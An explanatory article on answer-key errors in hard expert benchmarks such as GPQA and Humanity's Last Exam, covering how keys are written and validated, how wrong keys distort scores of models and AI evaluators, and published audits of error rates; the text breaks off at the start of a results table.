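# Answer-key errors in the hardest expert-level questions

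## How expert question sets are built and used to test evaluators

Researchers test what AI systems know with question sets called benchmarks. Nearly every benchmark has an *answer key*, the list of answers graded as correct. An *answer-key error* is a keyed answer that is wrong or is not the only defensible answer to the question as written. Keys for school-level questions are easy to check because many people know the answers. In recent years researchers have also built sets of questions that experts write to be as hard as possible, and auditors later found many errors in the keys.

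Answer-key errors distort the scores of the AI systems that answer the questions and the scores of *evaluators*, the people or AI systems that judge whether an answer is right. An evaluator's score depends on the key only indirectly, so its distortion is harder to see.

### The main question sets

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers mostly use its 198-question "Diamond" subset. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA's makers wanted questions that highly skilled people outside the field would get wrong even with unrestricted web access.

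Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. Of these questions, 24% are multiple-choice and the rest ask for a short exact answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) meant it to be the last broad, closed-ended academic exam that AI systems would need.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath to track how close AI systems come to research-level mathematics. It has 338 original problems, 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A program checks each submitted answer, which is often a whole number or a symbolic expression.

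MMLU is an older and easier set of multiple-choice questions than HLE, covering a wide range of academic subjects. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on it when HLE appeared.

### From author to key

The person who writes an expert-level question normally also writes its answer key. The answer usually can't be copied from a textbook, because HLE and FrontierMath both require original questions, and HLE accepts material from unpublished research.

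Other people then check the question. A *validator* tries to answer it without the key, and the organisers compare the validator's answer with the author's. A *reviewer* reads the question with the author's answer and explanation, and decides whether it is good enough to admit. Validating takes much more work than reviewing but gives better evidence about the key, because a validator who reaches the keyed answer has done so independently, or by guessing, which works a quarter of the time on a four-option question.

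GPQA relied on expert and non-expert validators to test its questions. In a post on an NYU site, one of the set's creators gives rough times per question of 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each of two expert validators and 20 for each of three non-experts, at an average of almost $100 an hour. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes on average, partly because correct answers earned them large bonuses. Writers revised a question only once, after the first expert had tried it. A question entered the Diamond subset if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts gave the keyed answer or one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Over the whole set, the experts agreed with the key 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, and this gap is what "Google-proof" means in practice.

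HLE instead collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, who supplied an answer and a detailed explanation with each one. Each question then had to pass a *model filter*, which admits a question only if chosen AI models fail to give the keyed answer. All of the models had to miss an exact-answer question, and all but one had to miss a multiple-choice question, to allow for a lucky guess. The filter compared the models' answers with the author's own key before any human reviewer saw the question. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

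The reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with scores and suggestions for the author. In the second, the organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers chose which questions to keep. The review instructions focused on form and difficulty. Questions had to be precise, have one objective answer, be at graduate level or above, and not turn up in a web search. Reviewers also had to consider whether the answer made sense, but they did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers expected a typical review to last three to five minutes, which is only enough time to check whether an answer is plausible when the question took an expert days of laboratory work to develop.

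For FrontierMath, Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) describe in *FrontierMath* how expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and aimed to keep the chance of guessing the answer below 1%. These requirements limit the form an answer can take. A contributor to the hardest tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that however abstract the question, the answer had to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more. (Epoch AI's own rules are a little looser and allow other mathematical objects.) A program can instantly compare such a number with the key, which Besiroglu and colleagues call automatic verification. Where the program tests for an exact match, it establishes only that the submitted number equals the keyed number. The author and the reviewers are responsible for making sure that the keyed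 number solves the problem.

### Scoring an answerer and scoring an evaluator

Answer keys are usually used to score whoever answers the questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* test is a very simple example. The model picks one of four options, and its score is the share of questions on which its choice matches the key. In the Institute's December 2025 runs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% on the Diamond subset.

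Short written answers need one more step because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2. HLE gives a language model the response and the keyed answer and instructs it to judge only whether they match, without attempting the problem or arguing for any other answer. This check assumes that the key is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the verdict as a function of the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, $v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$.

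Some evaluators have no answer key and must judge whether an answer is right from the question and the answer alone. People want such evaluators because no key exists for the answers they most need checked. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (August 2026) starts from the hypothesis that an evaluator without a key can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem, and so treats judging as a hidden attempt at answering. The hypothesis covers only tasks that have a single answer and give the evaluator no outside evidence, but most expert question sets fit that description.

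*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) shows how much the key helps in judging calculations about a type of solar cell. With the key, a 14-billion-parameter model agreed with the computed truth on 88.4% of answers. Without it, neither that model nor a smaller one could reliably tell right answers from wrong. Both models are small by current standards, so the drop may be smaller for stronger judges.

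To find out how good an evaluator is without the key, researchers still need the key themselves. They collect candidate answers, compare each with the key, and record the result as a *reference label*: the verdict "right" or "wrong" on a given answer, derived from the answer key. A collection of cases with reference labels is a *gold set*. The evaluator then judges each case without seeing key or label. Its *measured accuracy* is the share of cases on which it agrees with the reference label, and its *true accuracy* is the share on which its verdict is in fact right. For $n$ cases, with $v_i$ for the verdict, $\ell_i$ for the label and $t_i$ for the truth about answer $i$,

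$$\text{measured} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i = \ell_i], \qquad \text{true} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i = t_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if not. Only the first of these is something anyone can compute. The two are guaranteed to coincide if every label is correct.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) has already used HLE for this purpose. One language model labelled candidate answers by comparing them with the HLE key, and then a second model, which saw neither the key nor the labels, ranked the candidates. A human checked the first model's labels and agreed with 120 of the 124 that the human could judge clearly. This is good evidence that the first model matched answers to the key correctly, but it doesn't show whether the key was right, because the human used the same key.

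*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) built its gold set from questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Evaluators had to pick the right answer from a pair, and saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour one position. Many strong models of the time did barely better than chance on the 350 pairs. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) built judging cases from MMLU and found that the majority vote of 17 AI judges disagreed with the label about 23% of the time.

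Many researchers prefer other statistics to accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid it because an evaluator that marks every answer correct scores well when most answers are correct. Others report how often an evaluator accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. All of these statistics rely on the same labels, so a wrong label affects them all.

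### One question followed through

Suppose a chemist writes this question for a set like HLE: how many stereoisomers does 2,3,4-trihydroxypentanedioic acid have? (Real questions in these sets are mostly harder. This one is small enough to work through.)

Stereoisomers are molecules with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. This acid is a chain of five carbon atoms that reads the same from either end, and carbons 2, 3 and 4 each carry an OH group. Carbons 2 and 4 can each have one of two arrangements, written R and S. If both are R, moving the OH group on carbon 3 to the other side gives the same molecule seen from the other end, so there is only one stereoisomer. The same is true if both are S. If one is R and the other S, the two positions of the OH group on carbon 3 give two different molecules. The acid therefore has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 stereoisomers.

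A chemist enters 4 as the answer key and explains why. The models used to filter questions all answer 8 because they fail to account for the symmetry. A reviewer reads the chemist's explanation, finds it sensible and approves the question.

Later, a research team uses the question in a gold set. The team collects three answers from AI systems (4, 3 and 8), and a program compares them with the key and labels them right, wrong and wrong. The evaluator under test receives the question with one answer at a time. It solves the problem correctly and returns the same three labels. Its measured accuracy and its true accuracy are both 3 out of 3.

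Tartaric acid, a shorter relative, has three stereoisomers. If the chemist wrongly assumes that the extra carbon in the middle doesn't change that number, the key becomes 3. The filter models' answer of 8 doesn't match this key either, so the question still goes to a reviewer. The explanation reads well, and a reviewer with five minutes approves the question. The same three answers go into the gold set, and the same evaluator gives the same verdicts.

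| Answer to judge | In fact | Label if the key is 4 | Label if the key is 3 | Verdict of the sound evaluator | Verdict of an evaluator that makes the chemist's slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

With the wrong key, the sound evaluator's measured accuracy falls from 3 out of 3 to 1 out of 3, although its true accuracy is still 3 out of 3. The evaluator in the last column, which makes the same mistake as the chemist, has a perfect measured score but a true accuracy of 1 out of 3, so a team choosing between the two by measured accuracy would choose the wrong one. The answer 8 gets the right label under either key because it matches neither the true answer nor the mistaken one. The number of labels that a wrong key makes wrong therefore depends on which answers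 the team collected.

An answer key can also fail because the question is ambiguous, even if the chemistry is correct. If the question had asked loosely for the number of "forms", an expert could defend 3 by counting a pair of mirror-image molecules as one form, or 4 by counting them separately.

### Why hard questions are the difficult case

People want to know how reliable evaluators are on questions that few can answer, and the answer keys to those questions are also written by only a few people. The demand comes largely from research on scalable oversight, or how humans can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the situations that matter for oversight are those where people must assess issues outside their own expertise. An easy gold set, whose labels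 anyone can verify, does not test this.

An alternative to an answer key is to ask a crowd of people which answers are right. Tan and colleagues used keys because crowd workers make mistakes on hard material and tend to favour answers that are longer or sound more plausible. But a key also relies on human judgement, from a smaller and better qualified group. For an HLE question, that group may be one author and one to three reviewers, and only the author had to solve the problem before the set's first release.

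Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found most of them either saturated (top models already score near the maximum) or noisily labelled, so they used programming tasks and grid puzzles instead, where a program can check the answer. For programming tasks, the program runs the code against test cases, which can be incomplete but do not depend on one expert's final answer. Most questions in chemistry, medicine or history have no such check. When a capable evaluator disagrees with a label in these fields, either may be wrong, but every disagreement counts as an evaluator error in the measured accuracy.

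## Wrong keys, faulty questions and expert disagreement

Auditors usually find suspect keys by looking for questions where an expert or a strong AI model gives a different answer from the key. Such disagreement can have several causes, which audits often count together. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, had an AI model check the keys of 612 medical exam questions, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed on them or every model missed them. The model faulted 125 keys, even after a second check by a reviewer instructed to defend the published answer, but it classified only 22 of the 125 as wrong. It rated 63 questions ambiguous or flawed, found an equally defensible second answer to 37, and judged 3 keys outdated. No clinician confirmed these verdicts, so the split is rough.

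### Five causes of disagreement

The simplest cause is a wrong key to a sound question. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from a set of children's arithmetic problems. Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, and the key is 9, so careful readers who answer 6 lose the point to anyone who just adds the numbers. A wrong key does more harm per question than the other faults because it rewards the mistake. It is also the easiest fault to repair, since only the key has to change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two such repairs among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. In one, the key had listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

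An ambiguous or underspecified question doesn't contain enough information to determine a single answer. In one question from the same arithmetic set, a grasshopper jumps 13 inches, which is "2 inches farther than the grasshopper", and the question asks how far the frog jumped. The key is 11. The author presumably meant "farther than the frog", and a reader who guesses this gets the point, so the score partly measures how well people guess what authors meant. Someone has to rewrite this kind of question, because a new key can't fix it.

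Other questions are clear but have several correct answers, of which the key lists only one. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which classifies the errors in MMLU, mentions options that contain a synonym of the keyed answer. Suppose a question about painkillers offers both "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid", which are the same substance. Someone who knows the answer has to guess which name the key accepts, and loses the point half the time. In general, if $k$ options are correct and the key accepts one, a person who knows the subject scores $1/k$ on average. These questions can be fixed by accepting every correct answer or removing the duplicates.

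Some questions concern matters that the field has not settled. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used 48 questions about Lojban, a constructed language, each asking which of two sentences was grammatical. One experienced speaker rejected 18 of them, arguing that both sentences broke a rule of sentence construction. The other reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, stood by the official answers, replying that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. On a question like this, an answerer can lose the point for belonging to a different school of thought from the question writer. Adding reviewers won't help, because they will divide in the same way. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) recommends either discarding such items or no longer requiring a single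 answer, for example by accepting any answer that trustworthy annotators support. A question writer can sometimes fix the question by naming an authority ("according to current US guidelines"), which makes it a question about that authority's position.

Finally, a competent expert can get a sound question wrong. In the stereoisomer question from the previous section, a chemist in a hurry might overlook the molecule's symmetry and answer 8 when the key correctly has 4. The question and key need no repair, and the score is unaffected. But an auditor might count the disagreement as a key error and remove the question. If this happens often, the set loses the questions hard enough to trip an expert.

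All of these except the expert's slip are answer-key errors, but some audit methods can't distinguish the slip from the rest. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a check in which five crowd workers reviewed each suspect label, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three endorsed it. This works for photographs of everyday objects, which most people can recognize. In graduate physics, a correct answer could fail the same vote because the question is difficult.

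(A score can also go wrong when question and key are both fine. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, list faulty grading as a separate problem, and say it costs more to detect because reviewers have to read the models' responses as well as the questions.)

### GPQA's validation figures

After Twitter users pointed out a mistake in one GPQA question, David Rein, one of the dataset's makers, replied that there were probably many more. Experts' answers had matched the key 65% of the time across all the questions collected, before any filtering, so he concluded that up to 35% of those questions could contain mistakes.

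He did not think the true figure was that high, because experts make mistakes too. The team read all of the validators' responses and found that in 25% of the disagreements the experts said they had made a mistake or described how they had made it. Counting these cases as agreement gives

$$0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 0.65 + 0.0875 = 0.7375 \approx 74\%,$$

which leaves about 26% of expert answers in unexplained disagreement with the key.

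The rule for entry to the Diamond subset applies the same correction to each question, excusing one expert's miss if that expert had demonstrably made a mistake. No Diamond question therefore has an unexplained expert disagreement. Rein still puts the true share of sound questions somewhere between 74% and 100%, because an expert can reach the keyed answer for a wrong reason. The upper figure counts every question without an unexplained disagreement as sound. The lower figure comes from the unfiltered set, so it assumes that the Diamond rule did not raise the share of sound questions. Rein guesses that false agreement is rare and the true share is near the top of the range, but he calls this an intuition with no measurements to support it.

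Recchia and colleagues later gave the 198 Diamond questions to 20 new experts, 17 of whom had doctorates in a relevant field. They set aside 7 questions (3.5%) because the new experts disagreed with the question writers. On several of the 7, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt. This fits Rein's guess, but the new experts read a worked solution that a language model had drafted from the question writer's explanation, then accepted or revised it, rather than solving the questions blind. It is easier to accept a plausible argument than to find one, so the 7 may well be an undercount.

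### From disagreement to error

Going from "26% of expert answers differ from the key" to "26% of keys are wrong" requires three unsafe assumptions: that a share of answers can be treated as a share of questions, that a validator who disagrees is right, and that a validator who agrees has confirmed the key.

GPQA had two expert validators per question, so the 65% expert accuracy is a share of answers. If each expert misses the keyed answer 35% of the time and the misses are independent, both experts miss on about 12% of questions and at least one misses on about 58%. If the experts always miss together, both figures are 35%. The same validation data can produce very different disagreement rates depending on how many experts must dissent for a question to count as disputed, so a published rate means little unless the procedure behind it is also known.

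The assumption that dissenting experts are right is weaker. Rein notes that even experts in the same subfield can know different things. The 25% of disagreements that his team could explain also included only cases where the expert recognised or described their mistake. Cases where the expert never noticed their mistake remain in the other 26%, so that figure probably overstates the share of faulty questions.

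Recchia and colleagues had the same problem with 319 medical exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians answered each question with web access, taking a median of 29 minutes. On 97 questions (30%), neither gave the keyed answer. The researchers could not tell whether the keys were wrong, the questions were simply hard, or the mostly UK-based doctors followed different practice standards from the US exam.

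The clinicians had also read a long answer by GPT-4 to each question. After the first 149 questions, the researchers told them that the model did badly on this material. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, then agreed with the key more often (58% of the time, up from 46%) and with the model less often. The other clinicians showed no such change. The questions before and after the warning were different, so this is not a clean experiment, but it suggests that some of this clinician's disagreement with the key came from trusting persuasive wrong answers.

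The share of disagreements that reveal a real key error varies widely between sets. *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, examined answers on which two AI models agreed with each other but not with the key. Checkers independently worked out 157 of these answers and proposed 8 key errors, and a second verifier confirmed 6, or about 4% of the 157. The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal included 94 questions that all twelve models got wrong according to the key, with at least eight agreeing on the same answer. The AI auditor and reviewer faulted the keys of 59 of these, or 63%. Part of the gap arises because the physics problems had already been through a main audit, and because agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between eight. But the medical verdicts also came from AI models, which may share mistakes with the models that took the test, and the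 reviewer reached the same answer as the majority in only 45 of the 94 cases.

Assuming that agreement confirms the key, by contrast, leads to an undercount of wrong keys. A validator who shares the author's misconception will choose the same wrong answer and appear to confirm it. A validator can also pick the keyed option by guessing, or for reasons unrelated to the author's.

Rein's example is the physics question that the Twitter users had criticised. It asks for the correct way to write the output state of a depolarising channel, a process that adds noise to a quantum state. The question refers to the "Kraus operators" of the state, but these are matrices that describe a process, and states do not have them. According to Rein, one of the coefficients was also wrong. The first expert nevertheless accepted the author's answer, admitted to a careless mistake, and said that a solver could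 have found the answer by eliminating options that failed certain mathematical conditions. The second expert noticed the faulty wording too late for the single round of revision, so it stayed. After the set's release, a physicist told Rein that the keyed option was correct.

Expert acceptance of this answer shows only that it was the best of the four options, not that the question was sound. The faulty wording doesn't make the key wrong, since only one option survived the elimination. But if the question had asked for a written formula, a solver who trusted the bad coefficient could have reached a wrong answer with no options to check it against. The first expert's remark also reads as if it was written after seeing the author's answer. If so, some of the "admitted mistakes" that raise agreement from 65% to 74% may be cases where an expert deferred to the author.

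A simple model puts both kinds of error together. Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong key, $s$ the chance that a validator misses the keyed answer when the key is right, and $m$ the chance that a validator gives the keyed answer when the key is wrong. The share of answers that disagree with the key is

$$d = (1-e)\,s + e\,(1-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{d-s}{1-s-m}.$$

With $d = 0.26$, GPQA's unexplained disagreement, the implied share of wrong keys is as follows.

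| Validator slips on sound questions ($s$) | No false agreement ($m = 0$) | $m = 0.25$ | $m = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 35% | 52% |
| 10% | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 8% | 11% | 20% |

The values of $s$ and $m$ are illustrative, but none is absurd. Random guessing alone gives $m = 0.25$. The implied error rate ranges from 8% to 52%, so 26% is not an upper limit. Narrowing the range would require measuring how often validators agree with a key for the wrong reason. Rein could think of only one way to do this: having the authors and validators talk through every question together.

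### The agreement ceiling

Rein's critics took one mistaken question as a sign that GPQA as a whole was untrustworthy. He replied that even a set with a large fraction of mistakes can be very useful, because the errors mostly affect the top of its scale. If 26% of the questions in the unfiltered set are faulty, a model that improves from 40% to 60% is getting more of the sound questions right, so the improvement reflects greater scientific ability. A model that scores above 74% must be giving the keyed answer to some faulty questions, so a higher score no longer simply shows more ability. Rein therefore suggests treating the expert agreement rate as a ceiling and not reading much into differences between models above it.

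The argument assumes, as Rein says in passing, that models learn to answer the good questions before they learn to give the "correct" answers to the faulty ones. If all models fail the faulty questions alike, every score falls by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The medical audit gives some support for this. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 faulted questions, every model's score rose by two to three percentage points, and the twelve models stayed in the same order, except that two were no longer tied.

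Errors can still greatly change a ranking when models score close to the maximum. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 5% of which are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared before the set was corrected, and second from the top afterwards. If strong models get almost all the sound questions right, most of the remaining differences between them come from the faulty ones. Rein's defence holds for a set on which models still score well below the maximum, and gets weaker as they improve.

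The ceiling on scores is also unclear. Someone who knows all the science would score 74% if 26% of the questions had wrong keys. If instead those 26% each had two equally good answers and the key listed only one, the same person would pick the keyed answer on half of them and score 87% on average. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the similar point that the same agreement score can go with very different reliability, depending on which items the annotators disagree about.

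Rein interprets a score clearly above the ceiling to mean that the model has become better at predicting question writers' mistakes. He considers this a real skill, and useful in many fields, but a different one from answering hard science questions correctly. Many mistakes are predictable, so a model can recognise a common misconception or an obvious misprint and answer as the question writer would have.

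A less interesting explanation is that the ceiling was too low. If many of the unexplained disagreements were validators' mistakes, a model that makes fewer mistakes will exceed the experts' agreement rate by answering correctly. The idea that human agreement sets a limit is old, but it was narrower at first. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of people marking noun phrases in text, treated each annotator's agreement with the gold standard as an upper bound for systems trained on that annotator's work. A model that didn't learn its physics from GPQA's validators isn't limited by their mistakes.

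*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a case where a model did pass the human level. Four people rated 168 images, and any two of them gave the same rating 58% of the time on average. An AI judge matched the majority rating 68% of the time, and after correcting for chance, it agreed with the majority better than any two of the people agreed with each other. A majority rating is easier to match than one person's because it cancels out some individual errors. GPQA's answer key is usually one author's answer, not a majority's, but where that answer is right, a model can likewise match it more often than a fallible second expert does.

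A score above the agreement rate therefore has two possible meanings, which can't be distinguished from the score alone. By September 2026 the best models scored about 95% on the Diamond subset, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Rein thinks Diamond remains a valid measure of ability beyond 74%, because he expects few of its questions to be faulty, but he warns that further gains will increasingly come from predicting the question writers' mistakes. Distinguishing the two would require examining the individual questions where experts disagree with the key and establishing which is right.

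## Counts of errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Auditors have published error rates for HLE ranging from about 15% to what looks like 73%. The rates differ mostly because the audits counted different things as errors and covered different questions.

### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried them on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and found many of the questions puzzling. It published an audit of the answers in July 2025, and *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) summarises it. FutureHouse used a literature-search agent called Crow and independent experts to check the answers to the 321 text-only questions in the two subjects, about an eighth of the public set, against published papers. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the keyed answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so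 were "nuanced", meaning the verdict could change with interpretation.

FutureHouse's own figure for the contradicted answers is 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, which it calls a 95% confidence interval. This margin is hard to match to the design. If a share $p$ of a random sample of $n$ questions fails, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which gives 5.0 points for $p = 0.29$ and $n = 321$. But the 321 questions were all the text-only ones in the two subjects, so a verdict on every one would leave no sampling error. The margin makes more sense if experts judged only some of the questions and FutureHouse generalised from those. With 150 questions, for instance, 3.7 points would be one standard error, and the 95% margin would be about 7.3 points. In any case, such a margin covers only chance variation. It doesn't allow for mistakes by the experts or for relevant papers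 that nobody found.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* described the contradicted answers as incorrect or misleading. That goes a little further than FutureHouse's criterion, because an answer can be correct even when a published paper contradicts it. But some of the nuanced questions may have a second defensible answer, which would make their keys errors too. If all the nuanced questions did, the error rate would be about 49%.

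One of the answers that FutureHouse found to be contradicted concerns the *beyond-use date* of a single-dose ampule, which is how long staff may keep using the drug after opening its sealed container in a sterile environment. The answer key gives 1 hour, and the question's author cites a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines. FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the 1-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, while staff must use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects that the author relied on a misleading presentation slide on a California pharmacy website. AI research tools often make the same mistake.

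Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element in the noble-gas column of the periodic table. The question's author presumably reasoned that oganesson must be rarer than any naturally occurring noble gas because laboratories have made only a handful of atoms of it. FutureHouse replied that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published accounts of the noble gases in terrestrial matter, including one from 2002. An expert who considered only naturally occurring gases would probably answer radon. The main fault is in the question, because its answer depends on what counts as a noble gas and as terrestrial matter.

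The snakefly question is closer to a borderline case. It asks what adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on", and the keyed answer is nectar. FutureHouse found records of related insects eating nectar but none for snakeflies, and a study of stomach contents found aphids and occasionally pollen. This is good evidence that snakeflies rarely eat nectar. But a single observation would make the keyed answer true, and the question's author claims that several papers report one. FutureHouse could not find such a report, which is weaker evidence against the answer than a paper contradicting it would be.

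### The HLE team's reply

By September 2025 the HLE team had updated its paper to include a reply with lower error figures. Phan and colleagues describe two audits before release, each on a sample of 200 questions. Auditors from leading US universities checked the answers, and the original question authors could contest any disagreement.

The first round looked for types of question that tended to be imprecise. These included open-ended questions, questions that relied on rounded numbers, and questions from authors whose submissions reviewers had often rejected. The team then searched the rest of the set for similar questions and removed or revised them by hand. The second round used a new sample, so it tested the cleaned set and not just the questions that the auditors had already seen. It led to an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set, or about 385 of the 2,500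 questions. The usual margin for a sample of 200 is 5 points either way, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%. (No whole number of questions out of 200 comes to 15.4%, so the team probably dropped a few questions or adjusted the estimate in some way.)

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors published the final version of the paper in *Nature* in January 2026, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The disagreement rates did not change. The *Nature* version no longer mentions the five-minute limit on reviewers' checks, and it specifies that the auditors were students who solved the sampled questions in full. Full solutions are stronger evidence than the brief reviews before admission, although a student may be less qualified than the question's author.

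The organisers, auditors and question authors discussed each flagged error until they agreed, so the 15.4% excludes any objection that the auditors withdrew, rightly or wrongly. An author may have corrected an auditor who had missed a fact. But authors also have an interest in keeping their questions, and may have persuaded auditors who knew less about the subject to withdraw valid objections.

For biology, chemistry and health, the team ran a separate review in response to outside criticism and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, which the team considers close to FutureHouse's method. More than a quarter of the flags therefore disappeared when other reviewers and the author had their say. If FutureHouse's 29% shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to

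$$29\% \times \frac{18}{25} \approx 21\%,$$

not far from the team's own 18%. This is only a rough comparison, because the two audits did not use the same set of questions, and FutureHouse compared answers with the literature rather than counting dissenting experts. It does suggest that the review procedure accounts for much of the gap.

The HLE team gives several reasons why a single reviewer can be wrong. In some cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

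The team also argues that HLE deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own laboratory work, which outsiders often can't check in the literature. That would explain why a search might find no support for an answer, but it is a weaker explanation when published papers contradict the answer. A new experiment can overturn an old result, but until someone publishes or repeats it, others have only the contributor's word that the key is right. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the team's claim that every HLE question has an easily verifiable answer, and it doesn't apply to the ampule or oganesson questions, which depend on public standards and definitions.

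Finally, the team says that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option rather than a perfect answer. This could justify the key to the snakefly question. Several of its other options are plants or insects identified by names used in New Zealand, and the author says snakeflies don't live there, so nectar may be the best option even if the evidence for it is thin. But this argument can't justify a doubtful key to a short-answer question, and most HLE questions are short-answer.

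### Sorting all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger attempt to check HLE in *HLE-Verified*. The team works at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen language models. It examined the whole public set, confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised and re-checked 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

The revised and uncertain questions together make up 73% of HLE, but that figure is not the share of answers that are wrong.

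Outside experts first judged each question, its keyed answer and the author's explanation separately. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times each, and a program compared their answers with the key. In-house experts reviewed this evidence and confirmed a question only if they had positive reasons to think both the question and the answer were sound. Zhai and colleagues chose this strict rule because they thought admitting a faulty question would do more damage than leaving out a good one.

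If a question looked faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. AI models could generate more, and in-house experts then chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions in fields where experts could not reliably settle the answer went into the uncertain group. The other subjects (engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and miscellaneous) make up about 22% of HLE, or 550 questions, so they could account for most of the 689 uncertain questions.

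Many revisions also left the keyed answer unchanged. Some corrected the author's explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Among the unconfirmed mathematics questions, reviewers rejected 66% of the explanations but only 37% of the answers. In biology and medicine, the figures were 66% and 38%. Other revisions fixed notation. In computer science, 95% of the faults the team found in the wording of questions were errors of notation or terminology that affected the meaning.

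Some of the keys were simply wrong. One medical question described a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye, and the key placed the damage in the reticular formation of the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. In other cases the author had a point. A computer science question concerned *speculative decoding*, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. If the draft model gives a piece probability $P_{\text{draft}}$ and the checking model gives it $P_{\text{target}}$, the checking model accepts it with probability

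$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right).$$

The question was about the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used for both jobs. The two probabilities are then equal and $r = 1$, which is the corrected answer. The original answer was a rate below 1, with the rationale that computer chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently and rounding can change the probabilities. That answer is defensible for a real machine. Zhai and colleagues treat it as a confusion between the algorithm and the hardware, which is reasonable if the question was about theory.

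### How many scored questions changed

The share of questions whose wording or keyed answer changed is more useful, since only these changes can affect scores. Zhai and colleagues do not state this share, but readers can infer it from their model tests. They ran each model on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions, and reported separate scores for the questions whose wording or keyed answer they had revised.

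Let $f$ be the share of questions that changed in this way. If a model's score on the unchanged questions stays the same, its gain on the full set is $f$ times its gain on the changed questions. So

$$f = \frac{\text{gain on the full set}}{\text{gain on the changed questions}}.$$

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the changed questions, which gives $f = 9.95/38.04 \approx 26\%$. The scores and gains below are from the paper's main results table, and the last column is $f$, calculated from the gains.

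| Model | Score on changed questions, before | After | Gain on changed questions | Gain on full set | Implied share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
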